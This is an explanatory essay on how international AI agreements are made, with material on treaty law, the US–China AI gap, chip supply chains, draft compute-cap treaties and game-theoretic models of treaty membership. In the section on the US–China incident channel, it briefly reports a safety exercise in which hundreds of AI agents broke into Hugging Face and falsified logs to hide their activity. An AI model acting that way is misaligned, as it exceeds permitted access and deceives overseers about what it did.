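# Design of international AI agreements and the fragmentation of membership

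## How treaties gain members, and which countries lead in AI

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of promises between governments about how they, and the companies on their territory, will build or use AI systems. Proposals for such agreements have multiplied since 2023. Most concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals and found that most would regulate any model whose training takes more than a set amount of computation. Each state decides for itself whether to accept such a limit, so the effect of an agreement depends heavily on which states join.

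President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that American documents would from then on use "super intelligence", or SI, in place of AI, as Tom's Guide reported in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’*. An executive order tells federal agencies to use the new term, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), and the State Department has instructed its diplomats to do the same, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ αλλάζει όνομα και στην τεχνολογία*. Since the 1990s, however, researchers have used "superintelligence" to mean hypothetical machines that far outperform the best human minds in almost every field. An American proposal on "super intelligence" may therefore concern ordinary chatbots, and negotiators will have to define the term before they can agree on anything about it.

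### From a draft to a binding treaty

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, contains most of the rules for making treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, whatever its title.

Negotiators first draft a text and adopt it. At an international conference, adoption requires a vote of two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority decides to use another rule. Adoption settles the wording but does not commit any state to carry out the treaty.

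Signature usually comes next, and it is easy to overrate. Governments sign most large treaties "subject to ratification", which the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* describes as a sign of willingness to continue, without consent to the treaty's duties. A signatory of this kind owes only one thing: it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. It can end even that duty by making clear that it will not join. (For routine agreements between two states, signature alone is often enough.)

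Ratification is the act by which a state tells the others that it accepts the treaty as law. The time between signature and ratification lets a government win approval at home and pass any legislation the treaty requires. In the United States, approval requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which is one reason the country has signed many treaties it never joined. It signed the Vienna Convention in 1970, for example, and has not ratified it, although American officials treat many of its rules as binding custom. China joined the convention in 1997 by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification and exists for states that come to a treaty after others have negotiated and signed it.

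A treaty may not yet bind the states that have ratified it. It enters into force on the terms set in its text, commonly once a fixed number of states have ratified. Some treaties also require that certain kinds of states be among them, or that a waiting period pass. A condition on how many states, or which ones, must ratify is called a minimum participation clause. If the text sets no terms for entry into force, every negotiating state must first consent. An AI treaty could, for instance, take effect only after both the United States and China have ratified it. This would protect each from being bound without the other, but it would also let either block the treaty by not ratifying.

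A *party* is a state that has consented to a treaty that is in force for it. A *non-party*, which lawyers also call a "third State", is a state that never accepted the treaty or has left it. A state can become a party without accepting every clause by attaching a *reservation*, a statement that excludes or changes particular provisions for that state. The treaty must not forbid the reservation, and the reservation must be compatible with the treaty's purpose.

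Amendments also require consent. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it. This could matter a good deal for AI, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so any fixed limit on computation goes out of date. One draft treaty that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would have its parties meet at least once a year to revise the limit, and other researchers want revisions every couple of months. If each revision needed fresh ratification, some parties would soon be bound by an outdated limit. Drafters can avoid this by writing a quicker procedure into the original treaty, but states then have to accept in advance limits they have not seen.

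### What a treaty means for states outside it

Article 34 of the Vienna Convention sets the general rule that a treaty can neither impose duties on a non-party nor give it rights without its consent. The scholarly commentary *Article 34 General rule regarding third States* traces the rule to the sovereignty and independence of states, and adds that it is not absolute. The Convention itself contains two of the ways a treaty's rules can come to bind a non-party. The non-party can expressly accept a duty in writing, or a treaty rule can become customary law, which binds states whether or not they joined the treaty. Neither helps much with a reluctant state. The first requires the consent that is missing, and the second requires states to follow a practice widely and regard it as law, which is hard to achieve for rules about a technology that changes every few months.

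If the United States, Japan and the European Union's members signed a treaty capping the size of AI training runs, a company in a country that had not joined could exceed the cap without its government violating the treaty. The parties might still respond with trade measures.

Depth and breadth help measure what an agreement achieves under these conditions. *Depth* is how much the agreement changes what its members do, compared with what they would have done without it. A treaty that commits members only to what they already do has almost none. *Breadth* is how many of the states that matter to the problem are members, counted by capability as well as by number. A frontier AI treaty with 150 parties but without the United States and China would have many members but would miss most of what it was meant to govern.

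### Declarations and company pledges

Governments often sign texts that are not treaties, and a text's title is a poor guide to whether it is one. Two examples from the United Nations guide are the 1984 Joint Declaration between the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong, which is a treaty, and the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, which sets out aspirations. A text's status depends on whether the signers intended to create legal rights and duties. A text that states or companies sign without that intention is a *political declaration*. It needs no ratification, so it can appear within weeks, and a government that ignores it faces embarrassment and loss of trust.

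International work on AI has relied heavily on voluntary instruments, such as the 2019 principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the 2023 code of conduct from the Group of Seven's Hiroshima Process. The Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on AI, however, is a treaty.

A company pledge is legally weaker still. Companies cannot become parties to treaties under the Vienna Convention, which covers agreements between states. They can publish policies, and Scholefield and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have all described testing their models for some dangerous capabilities. A company can usually rewrite its own policy unless a national law or a contract requires the company to follow it. An AI treaty would affect these companies indirectly, by binding states, which must then make their companies comply. A state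 that fails to do so may not use its domestic law as an excuse.

### Why membership matters

The first reason for cooperation is that some of the harm from AI crosses borders. A model trained in one country can help a criminal attack computers in another, or give technical help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The gravest scenario, in which people lose control of an AI system, would not be confined to one country either. Experts disagree about how likely that is, but the argument for cooperation does not depend on it. Cyberattacks alone show that a country can regulate its own developers strictly and still be exposed to harm from systems built elsewhere.

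The second reason is rivalry. A state that slows its developers may lose ground to one that does not, so free-riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without accepting it oneself, can look safer. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, as arguing that democracies can slow down only by about as much as their lead over China. Trump has warned that regulation would help China. His adviser David Sacks told Fox News that China had already rejected a slowdown and that nobody could check whether it kept an AI promise, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). That last objection concerns *verification*, the means by which members check that others are keeping their promises. A social media account linked to Chinese state media expressed suspicion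 of the United States in turn, writing that substantive talks could start only after Washington had shown that safety rules bind its own companies. Qian doubts that a larger American lead would solve the problem, because nobody Qian asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough.

### Who can build frontier AI

The United States and China are the leading AI powers, and the United States is ahead. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single index. On that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. In November 2026 the best released model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 on a different index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from Beijing's Moonshot AI, scored 47, according to Tom's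 Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

The eighteen-point gap looks much narrower when measured in time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days that downloadable models take to reach scores that proprietary ones have already achieved, and on December 3 put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. Both figures can be right, because the leading models have improved so quickly that three months can make a difference of many points.

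Tom's Hardware thought China's lag could grow to nine months as the United States closes off chips and other shortcuts. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found the best Chinese model only 3% behind on one benchmark, LiveBench, with a score of 81.1 against 83.4. In the spring, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) described the gap as almost closed. These last two findings deserve less weight here because the first rests on a single test and the second describes 2025, before this autumn's American models. Rankings also change quickly. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September. A lag of three to nine months seems a fair estimate, though public rankings leave out models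 that companies have not released.

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier companies in the United States and a changing group of dozens of strong developers in China. Inspectors would presumably have more companies to inspect in China.

Other countries are well behind. In Epoch AI's figures, a May 2025 model from the French company Mistral scored about 135, while OpenAI's o3, released that April, scored about 147. Britain has a part in frontier AI development through Google DeepMind, which Epoch lists under both the United States and the United Kingdom. France and similar countries are *middle powers*, states that have economic or diplomatic weight but are not close to building the most advanced AI.

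### Who controls the chips

Some states matter because of what they supply. Nvidia, an American company, designs the most sought-after AI chips. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes nearly all of them, chiefly in Taiwan, which cannot join most treaties in its own name. To make the most advanced chips, the company needs lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells. The fast memory beside the processor comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

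This concentration is a large part of why treaty proposals aim at computation. Unlike algorithms, chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and suppliers can withhold. American-led restrictions already keep China from buying the most advanced chips and the machines to make them, and Qian identifies the volume of advanced chips and memory as what limits Chinese developers. Electricity does not limit them, since China generates about twice as much as the United States.

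Chinese developers still get around the restrictions, though less than they did. They rented advanced chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia until Washington tightened its rules. The Chinese company Zhipu then reportedly delayed new models. DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, is moving its software to Huawei's domestic chips. If this succeeds, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan will have less influence over what China can train, and a treaty that relied on their cooperation would be less effective.

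### Models that anyone can download

Chips limit who can train a frontier model, but they do less to limit who can have one a few months later. Many developers publish their models' *weights*, the numbers that training produces, for anyone to download and run. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes these open-weight models from fully open-source ones, which also come with their training data and code. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Most of the popular open-weight models are Chinese. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, eight of the ten most used models in August had open weights, and seven of those came from China, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

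The strongest downloadable models are still practical only for governments, companies and well-funded groups, because running them takes far more hardware than downloading them. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and the non-profit Mozilla lists a set-up of 64 or more specialised chips for serving it. Weaker models run almost anywhere, but the best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top on the Artificial Analysis index.

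Capability also spreads through *distillation*, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. In September 2026, three American agencies, including the Federal Bureau of Investigation, accused Chinese companies of doing this aggressively. Several leading Chinese developers dispute that they owe their progress to it. Open weights are harder for a treaty to address. A government can order a company to stop serving a closed model, but once a model's weights are public, people in both party and non-party states have copies that no party can recall.

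## What members promise: legal force, limits and inspection

An AI agreement has to rely mainly on promises about how members train and test their models before release. A promise is *legally binding* if breaking it would violate international law. It is *precise* if two honest readers would agree on whether a given act breaks it. It is *checkable* if the other members can find out, through inspectors or their own intelligence services, whether a government is keeping it.

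A treaty need not be stricter than a pledge. Legal force, strict limits and inspection are separate qualities, and older weapons agreements often had some of these without the others.

| Text | Legally binding | Precise | Checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Yes | Yes: it lists chemicals and limits each party to one tonne of the most dangerous group | Yes: a permanent inspectorate visits declared sites |
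| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Yes | Partly: it bans germs and toxins in types and amounts that peaceful uses do not justify | No: it has no inspectors |
| Vienna Document on military activities in Europe (2011 version) | No | Yes: states give 42 days' notice of exercises with 9,000 or more troops | Yes: each state accepts up to three inspections a year |
| American and Soviet nuclear initiatives (1991) | No | Mostly: each side named kinds of short-range weapons it would withdraw or destroy | No: neither side gained a right to inspect |

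The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history. Western governments learned its extent only when scientists defected. Under the Vienna Document, states admitted inspectors for decades without any legal duty to do so. But an exact rule also shows a government that wants to evade it what it doesn't cover. The document requires no advance notice of exercises that commanders spring on their own troops, and from 2013 Russia held very large "snap" exercises of that kind.

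### A binding treaty with loose duties

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. In September 2024 it opened for signature its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. This is the first AI treaty meant to bind states in many parts of the world, and countries outside Europe can join.

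Parties to the convention must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights and prevent it from undermining elections and courts. They must uphold general principles such as transparency, accountability, equality and privacy. People whose rights an AI system seriously affects must have enough information to challenge its use, and a way to complain. Each party must also have a procedure for finding and reducing the risks of AI systems, and must consider whether to ban some uses, though it does not have to ban any.

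These are real duties, but two governments with very different laws could both claim to meet them. The convention sets no limit on training and no test that a model must pass. Many clauses call for "appropriate" measures, and each party largely judges for itself what is appropriate. A country that already has strong privacy and equality laws might change little on joining, so the agreement would be shallow for it.

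The convention is less strict with private companies than with the state. It applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a party must address the risks, but it may do so either by applying the convention's own principles or by taking other measures that serve the same purpose, and it must declare which it has chosen.

The convention does not cover national defence. A party also need not apply the rules to activities that protect its national security, although those activities must still respect international law. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is mostly exempt too, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption may matter most for frontier AI, because developers train models and do much of their testing before release. A company could train a dangerous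 model in a party's territory without the convention's main duties applying until it made the model available.

The convention also does not provide for inspectors. Parties report to a conference of all the parties on what they have done, within two years of joining and at intervals after that. Each party sets up its own oversight body at home, and parties settle disputes by negotiation. The European Court of Human Rights can still hear complaints against Council of Europe members under the older human rights convention, so a European victim of a government's AI system may have a remedy that the new treaty does not create.

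The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed on the opening day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. By autumn 2025, China had not signed and the convention still lacked the ratifications it needed. More signatories may have ratified it since, and the Council of Europe's treaty office keeps the current count. Signing alone commits these states to very little. US ratification looks unlikely for now. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* from VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.

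Scholefield and colleagues list the convention among international efforts that many researchers consider insufficient, because so many of them rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles. This criticism seems fair when applied to the convention's effect on frontier AI. But the drafters mainly wanted to protect people from uses of AI by governments and companies, and a general duty that courts and legislatures can build on may be quite valuable for that purpose.

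### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have no AI treaty with each other. When Xi Jinping visited Washington from September 23 to 25, 2026, each government published its own list of results, and the lists nearly match on AI. The American fact sheet, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes, announces a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", another exchange by November, and an agreement to establish a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has the same elements in its seventh item.

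According to the White House, the leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's list doesn't include this agreement and uses the term "AI" throughout.

Each government has committed in writing to talk and to set up a channel, but only the date of the next exchange is precise. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who negotiated for the United States, had indicated a few days before the summit that these terms were unsettled. In *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, he describes an "incident line" and a wish to start discussing protocols so that both sides could agree on the leading dangers. His examples were uncontrollable agents (AI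 systems that act on their own) and hackers who work for no state.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that for a channel to work, each government would first have to make its main AI companies report serious incidents to it. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff to the job. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

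The choice between these triggers would matter. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Washington would presumably have had to tell Beijing about this under Triolo's trigger, although both companies are American, but might not have had to under Chan's. Compliance would be hard to check under either trigger, since a government that kept quiet about an incident in its own laboratories would probably not be caught unless the other side's spies found out.

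Bessent went further in November, but he did so in speeches and interviews. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. This expectation does not oblige any developer to test anything. Bessent also said the countries "are establishing" the incident channel, which suggests it was not yet working.

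Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. The account does not mention military decisions. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found a promise of greater cooperation on AI in the Chinese account, but no major breakthrough.

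The next day, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the leaders had reached an understanding about war. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it. In one, humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, both sides agree that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The difference is large. An army whose general orders an attack and whose software then picks every target would satisfy the second version and probably break the first. VOA reports that the understanding was in no written statement released after the talks, so its content depends on an American official's recollection. (In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed on something narrower and clearer, that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and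 the White House put that in writing.)

Even if states agreed on a text, compliance would be hard to check. Foreign inspectors are unlikely to get access to a military command system, and a human can be "involved" just by approving whatever a machine proposes. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless clear limits reserve certain decisions for humans.

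The arrangements still have some value. Chris McGuire, a former American National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might be close to the most that relations between the countries would allow, but that dialogue could still help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that analysts similarly valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. A channel would justify the effort of building it if it carried one timely warning during a cyberattack, but it does not limit what either country trains.

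### A draft treaty that would cap training

Researchers have written much stricter texts, which no government has adopted. One of the most complete appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). All four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that believes superintelligence built with anything like today's methods is likely to cause human extinction. Their agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people continue to use existing AI.

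The limits use FLOP, short for floating-point operations, the elementary calculations that a chip performs. Members would prohibit any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring by the coalition's authorities, and smaller runs would need neither. For a standard language model, engineers estimate the total as

FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D,

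where N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with 20 billion parameters, trained on 8 trillion tokens, would take about 9.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and come in just under the ban. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Developers could not train either of them again under the agreement.

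Inspectors could monitor the chips instead of trusting a developer's figures for N and D. Intelligence and police agencies would first find existing chips, using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are visits to a suspect site that a member can demand. The coalition would then track every new chip from the factory, which is feasible because so few companies make them. Finally, inspectors would monitor what the chips do, starting with whether they are training new models or running old ones. This would at first require continuing physical access to data centres, but tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do part of the monitoring.

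To keep chips within this system, the agreement would ban clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at a precision common in training. If developers get half of that in practice, 16 chips would perform 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and take about four years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but only about two weeks to reach 10<sup>22</sup>. The rule would therefore do much to prevent prohibited runs but little to prevent unapproved runs in the middle band, which a determined group could carry out on hardware it may legally keep outside monitored sites.

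Someone could also link many small clusters over the internet. A hundred of them would in theory need only two weeks to reach the banned amount of computation, although slow connections would greatly reduce their speed. Investigators might still notice a hundred purchases, or hear from one of the many people involved.

The draft is much less exact about research. Better algorithms get more capability from the same computation, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They would detect violations through interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods. But violations would be hard to detect because a useful idea can fit on a whiteboard, and honest experts would often disagree about whether a paper on faster training falls under the ban. The research ban would have the same legal force as the agreement's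 cap, even though inspectors could check the cap fairly well and the ban only poorly.

The authors partly acknowledge this problem. They think the scheme would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but that advances in AI could weaken it. They also warn that inspections could leak sensitive information. The United States and China, the first members of the draft's governing Executive Council, would each be able to verify compliance independently, so neither would have to rely on an international body's findings. Experience with challenge inspections is less encouraging. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed them since 1997, but no party requested one in its first twenty-five years, probably because accusing another government so openly damages diplomatic relations.

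### A draft treaty that would restrict after an audit

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which developers could legally cross a computation threshold, but doing so would trigger an audit of the model, the developer's information security and how the company governs itself. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. The treaty is "conditional" because it restricts a developer only after such a finding.

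The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed disagree on where to set the threshold, with figures from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The European Union's AI Act uses 10<sup>25</sup> to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and Biden's 2023 executive order required reports above 10<sup>26</sup>. A low threshold covers more dangerous models but also requires audits of many harmless ones. Including harmless models matters less in this treaty than in one that bans every model above the threshold.

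Inspectors would have to find large undeclared training runs, which would require much the same information about chips as the proposal by Scher and colleagues does. They would also have to examine the declared models, and the science of testing models is weak. Small changes in the wording of a test can change a model's score considerably, and nobody can list in advance every way a model might do harm. Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

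Test results can also be hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes may still be harmless. A model may answer biology questions well without being able to help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti would therefore design tests around evidence that would persuade policymakers to act, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts with AI help could produce a bioweapon. (Presumably with a harmless stand-in.)

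Much would then depend on who bears the burden of proof. If the institutes must show that a model is dangerous, an inconclusive audit lets development continue. Two other researchers, Miotti and Wasil, would require developers to supply positive evidence of safety, so an inconclusive audit would stop development. With today's tests many audits would be inconclusive, so the clause assigning the burden of proof could matter more than the threshold.

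Choosing the judges is also difficult. In early 2025, Scholefield and colleagues counted safety institutes or similar bodies in the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. A network of those bodies would have no Chinese member, and China would be very unlikely to let it pause a Chinese company's work. If China joined, the United States would have the same worry about the network pausing American companies' work. The cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues avoids some of this dispute because counting operations takes less judgement than assessing danger. However, the cap would stop a safe model as readily as a dangerous one.

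### Vague law or a precise pledge

Suppose the United States and China could have only one of two agreements. The first is a ratified treaty that obliges both to keep advanced AI under human control, but contains no definitions and provides for no inspectors. The second is a joint declaration, without legal force, that neither will for two years allow a training run above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and that each will admit the other's inspectors to its largest data centres.

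One argument for a treaty is that it is harder to abandon quietly than a pledge, which may last only as long as the government that made it. Biden set a precise reporting threshold in an executive order, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. A party that breaks a treaty also gives the others legal grounds to respond. Vague wording stays relevant longer than a number that new training methods can make obsolete. Most importantly, states can add specific obligations to a general treaty later. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer contained little more than duties to cooperate and to take appropriate measures. Two years later, states added the Montreal Protocol, which set dates for cutting named chemicals.

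Supporters of the declaration would answer that legal force matters least between great powers. The United States refused to comply when the International Court of Justice ruled against it in the Nicaragua case in 1986, and China rejected the 2016 arbitration award on the South China Sea. They would argue that either country would hold back from racing if it had good evidence that the other was not racing, and that only the declaration provides such evidence. Unlike the treaty, the declaration also answers David Sacks's complaint that nobody could check a Chinese promise. It could also start without the two-thirds Senate vote that has kept the United States out of many treaties.

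For these two countries, the pledge seems worth more over the next few years than an undefined duty. They distrust each other too much for such a duty to change what their laboratories do, and the ozone convention grew quickly partly because the scientific evidence became stronger and substitutes for the chemicals appeared. The undefined duty could well be worth more among states that share a human rights court and usually obey it.

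However, the pledge does depend on law for inspections, because private companies own most American data centres and a president's promise to Beijing gives Chinese inspectors no right to enter them. The owners would have to agree, or Congress would have to pass a law requiring them to let inspectors in.

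## Why strict agreements tend to attract fewer members

A cap on training runs enforced by foreign inspectors is far more demanding for a government than a channel for reporting incidents. Many economists and political scientists would expect fewer states to accept the cap, because in their view stricter agreements tend to attract fewer members. There are several separate arguments for this view, and they do not apply equally well to AI.

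### Depth, punishment and membership

In the early 1990s, a group of scholars led by the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes pointed out that states keep most of their treaties, even though they are rarely punished for breaking them. The group concluded that punishment matters little and that most breaches come from vague wording or a lack of money and staff. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that governments choose which treaties to write, and mostly write undemanding ones. They compared the Chayes group's reasoning to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may play no more wrong notes than before, because it has switched to easier music.

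Their own argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The deeper a treaty is, the more a member can gain by cheating, and this gain grows faster than the benefit of keeping the treaty.
2. A deeper treaty therefore needs a heavier punishment to hold it together.
3. Punishing is costly for the states that do it, so governments are reluctant to commit themselves to it.
4. Some states will want to cheat more often than others.
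5. Without heavy punishment, then, a deep treaty is likely to last only if it leaves out the states most tempted to cheat.

They illustrated the first two steps with two countries that each charge tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts the tariffs by 5% holds if each country threatens to abandon it for two periods after the other breaches it. Deeper cuts require the threat of a longer abandonment. With the numbers they chose, even a threat to abandon the treaty forever could not sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

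The historical evidence is mixed. SALT II, a 1979 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, had no punishments and let the number of nuclear weapons grow by at least half. When governments deepened the world's trade rules in the 1990s, they also made retaliation against violators close to automatic. Both cases fit the argument, but the superpowers' later missile treaties made deep cuts without any provision for punishment. Downs and colleagues suspect that these cuts look deeper than they were, since the Soviet Union was collapsing anyway. That explanation is less convincing for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which came four years before the collapse. They wrote that they "do not know" whether states must choose between a deep agreement and a large membership.

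The economist Scott Barrett thought that this debate had failed to separate the problem of keeping members honest from the problem of getting states to join. International law has a strong norm that states should keep the treaties they accept, but no norm that they should accept any. So in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) assumed that every member keeps its word perfectly, and asked whether free-riding would still be a problem. He found that it would, and that getting states to join was the harder problem. The worst a cheating member can usually do is behave like a non-member, so a threat strong enough to stop members from leaving also stops them from cheating.

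### Twenty identical states

To illustrate Barrett's reasoning, suppose that twenty identical states each decide whether to restrain their AI developers. Each state that does so gives each of the twenty, including itself, a benefit of 1 but loses 3.5. If *k* states restrain their developers, each of them has a net benefit of *k* − 3.5, and each of the others has a net benefit of *k*.

No state will act alone, since it would lose 3.5 to gain 1. If all twenty acted, each would have a net gain of 16.5. This is a many-player *prisoners' dilemma*, in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone cooperated.

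Suppose the states sign a treaty whose members decide together and restrain themselves only if they gain jointly. A treaty among three states would do nothing, because each member would get −0.5 from joint restraint. With four members, each member gets 0.5, while each of the sixteen outsiders gets 4.

This treaty of four is self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. If one of the four left, the other three would give up, and the leaver would get nothing instead of 0.5. A fifth state would get 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 by joining, less than the 4 it already gets outside. In a treaty of five or more states, up to all twenty, any member would do better to leave, because the rest would still gain from continuing and the leaver would save 3.5 while losing only 1.

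The world gets 66 from the treaty (four times 0.5 plus sixteen times 4), a fifth of the 330 it could have had. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) had already found, with more elaborate models, that such agreements achieve little when many countries share a resource.

The number four comes from the rule that stable membership is the smallest whole number greater than the cost of restraint divided by the benefit that restraint gives each state. In the table, the benefit is always 1 and only the cost changes.

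| Cost of restraint | Members of the stable treaty | Gain for each state if all twenty took part | Share of the possible world gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 18.5 | 10% |
| 3.5 | 4 | 16.5 | 20% |
| 10.5 | 11 | 9.5 | 55% |
| 19.5 | 20 | 0.5 | 100% |

It may seem backwards that costlier restraint produces a larger treaty. But what deters a member from leaving is the prospect that the others will then give up, and they will only give up if they were barely gaining in the first place. When restraint is cheap, a few states will carry on regardless, and everyone else can rely on them. Barrett concluded that a treaty can hold all the world's states only when they have little to gain from cooperating. On his account the near-universal ozone treaty is no exception, because a ban on the chemicals was worth so much to each industrial country that it would have wanted one even if no other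 country acted. (The treaty also used trade penalties against outsiders.)

A treaty that asks for less does not always gain members. If the twenty states could restrain themselves half as much, at half the cost and for half the benefit, the stable number of members would still be four. If restraint cost less than 1, all twenty would take part, but they would have restrained themselves even without a treaty. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* finds a more direct trade-off. It assumes that members cooperate only partially, which allows the group to grow large over time. However, broad agreements in that model are shallow and short-lived compared with narrow ones.

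### Would states carry out their threats?

Governments meet repeatedly, so they could threaten to abandon restraint for good if any state broke the agreement. In game theory, such a threat can sustain cooperation among any number of players who care enough about the future. Barrett doubts that states would carry it out. Suppose one of the twenty states cheats, then offers to make amends by being the only one to restrain itself for a period. The other nineteen would get 1 each in that period, but 16.5 each if they forgave the cheat at once. They would surely forgive it, and a state that expects forgiveness has little reason not to cheat. The threat would be believable with only four states, because punishing would bring 1 and forgiving 0.5, but it would not be believable with five.

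This conclusion depends on how many states must want to punish a cheat for the threat to be credible. *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (2009) shows that sufficiently patient states can sustain a fully efficient agreement that includes everyone. It uses a weaker test, under which a threat is credible unless every state would prefer to drop it. In the twenty-state example, three states could suspend their restraint for one period while the cheat made amends. Each of the three would get 17, slightly more than usual, so they would refuse to cancel the punishment. The cheat would lose 3, more than the 2.5 it gained by cheating.

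But the other sixteen would also lose 3 each, so they would probably press the three to stop. With AI, this kind of punishment would mean allowing three countries to resume training that everyone had agreed was dangerous. It is hard to imagine the rest accepting that.

### Different duties for different members

Another common argument for a trade-off between strictness and membership is that when one rule must suit every member, each reluctant state that joins weakens the rule towards what it can accept. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that this applies only when members must all do the same thing, and many treaties let them do different things.

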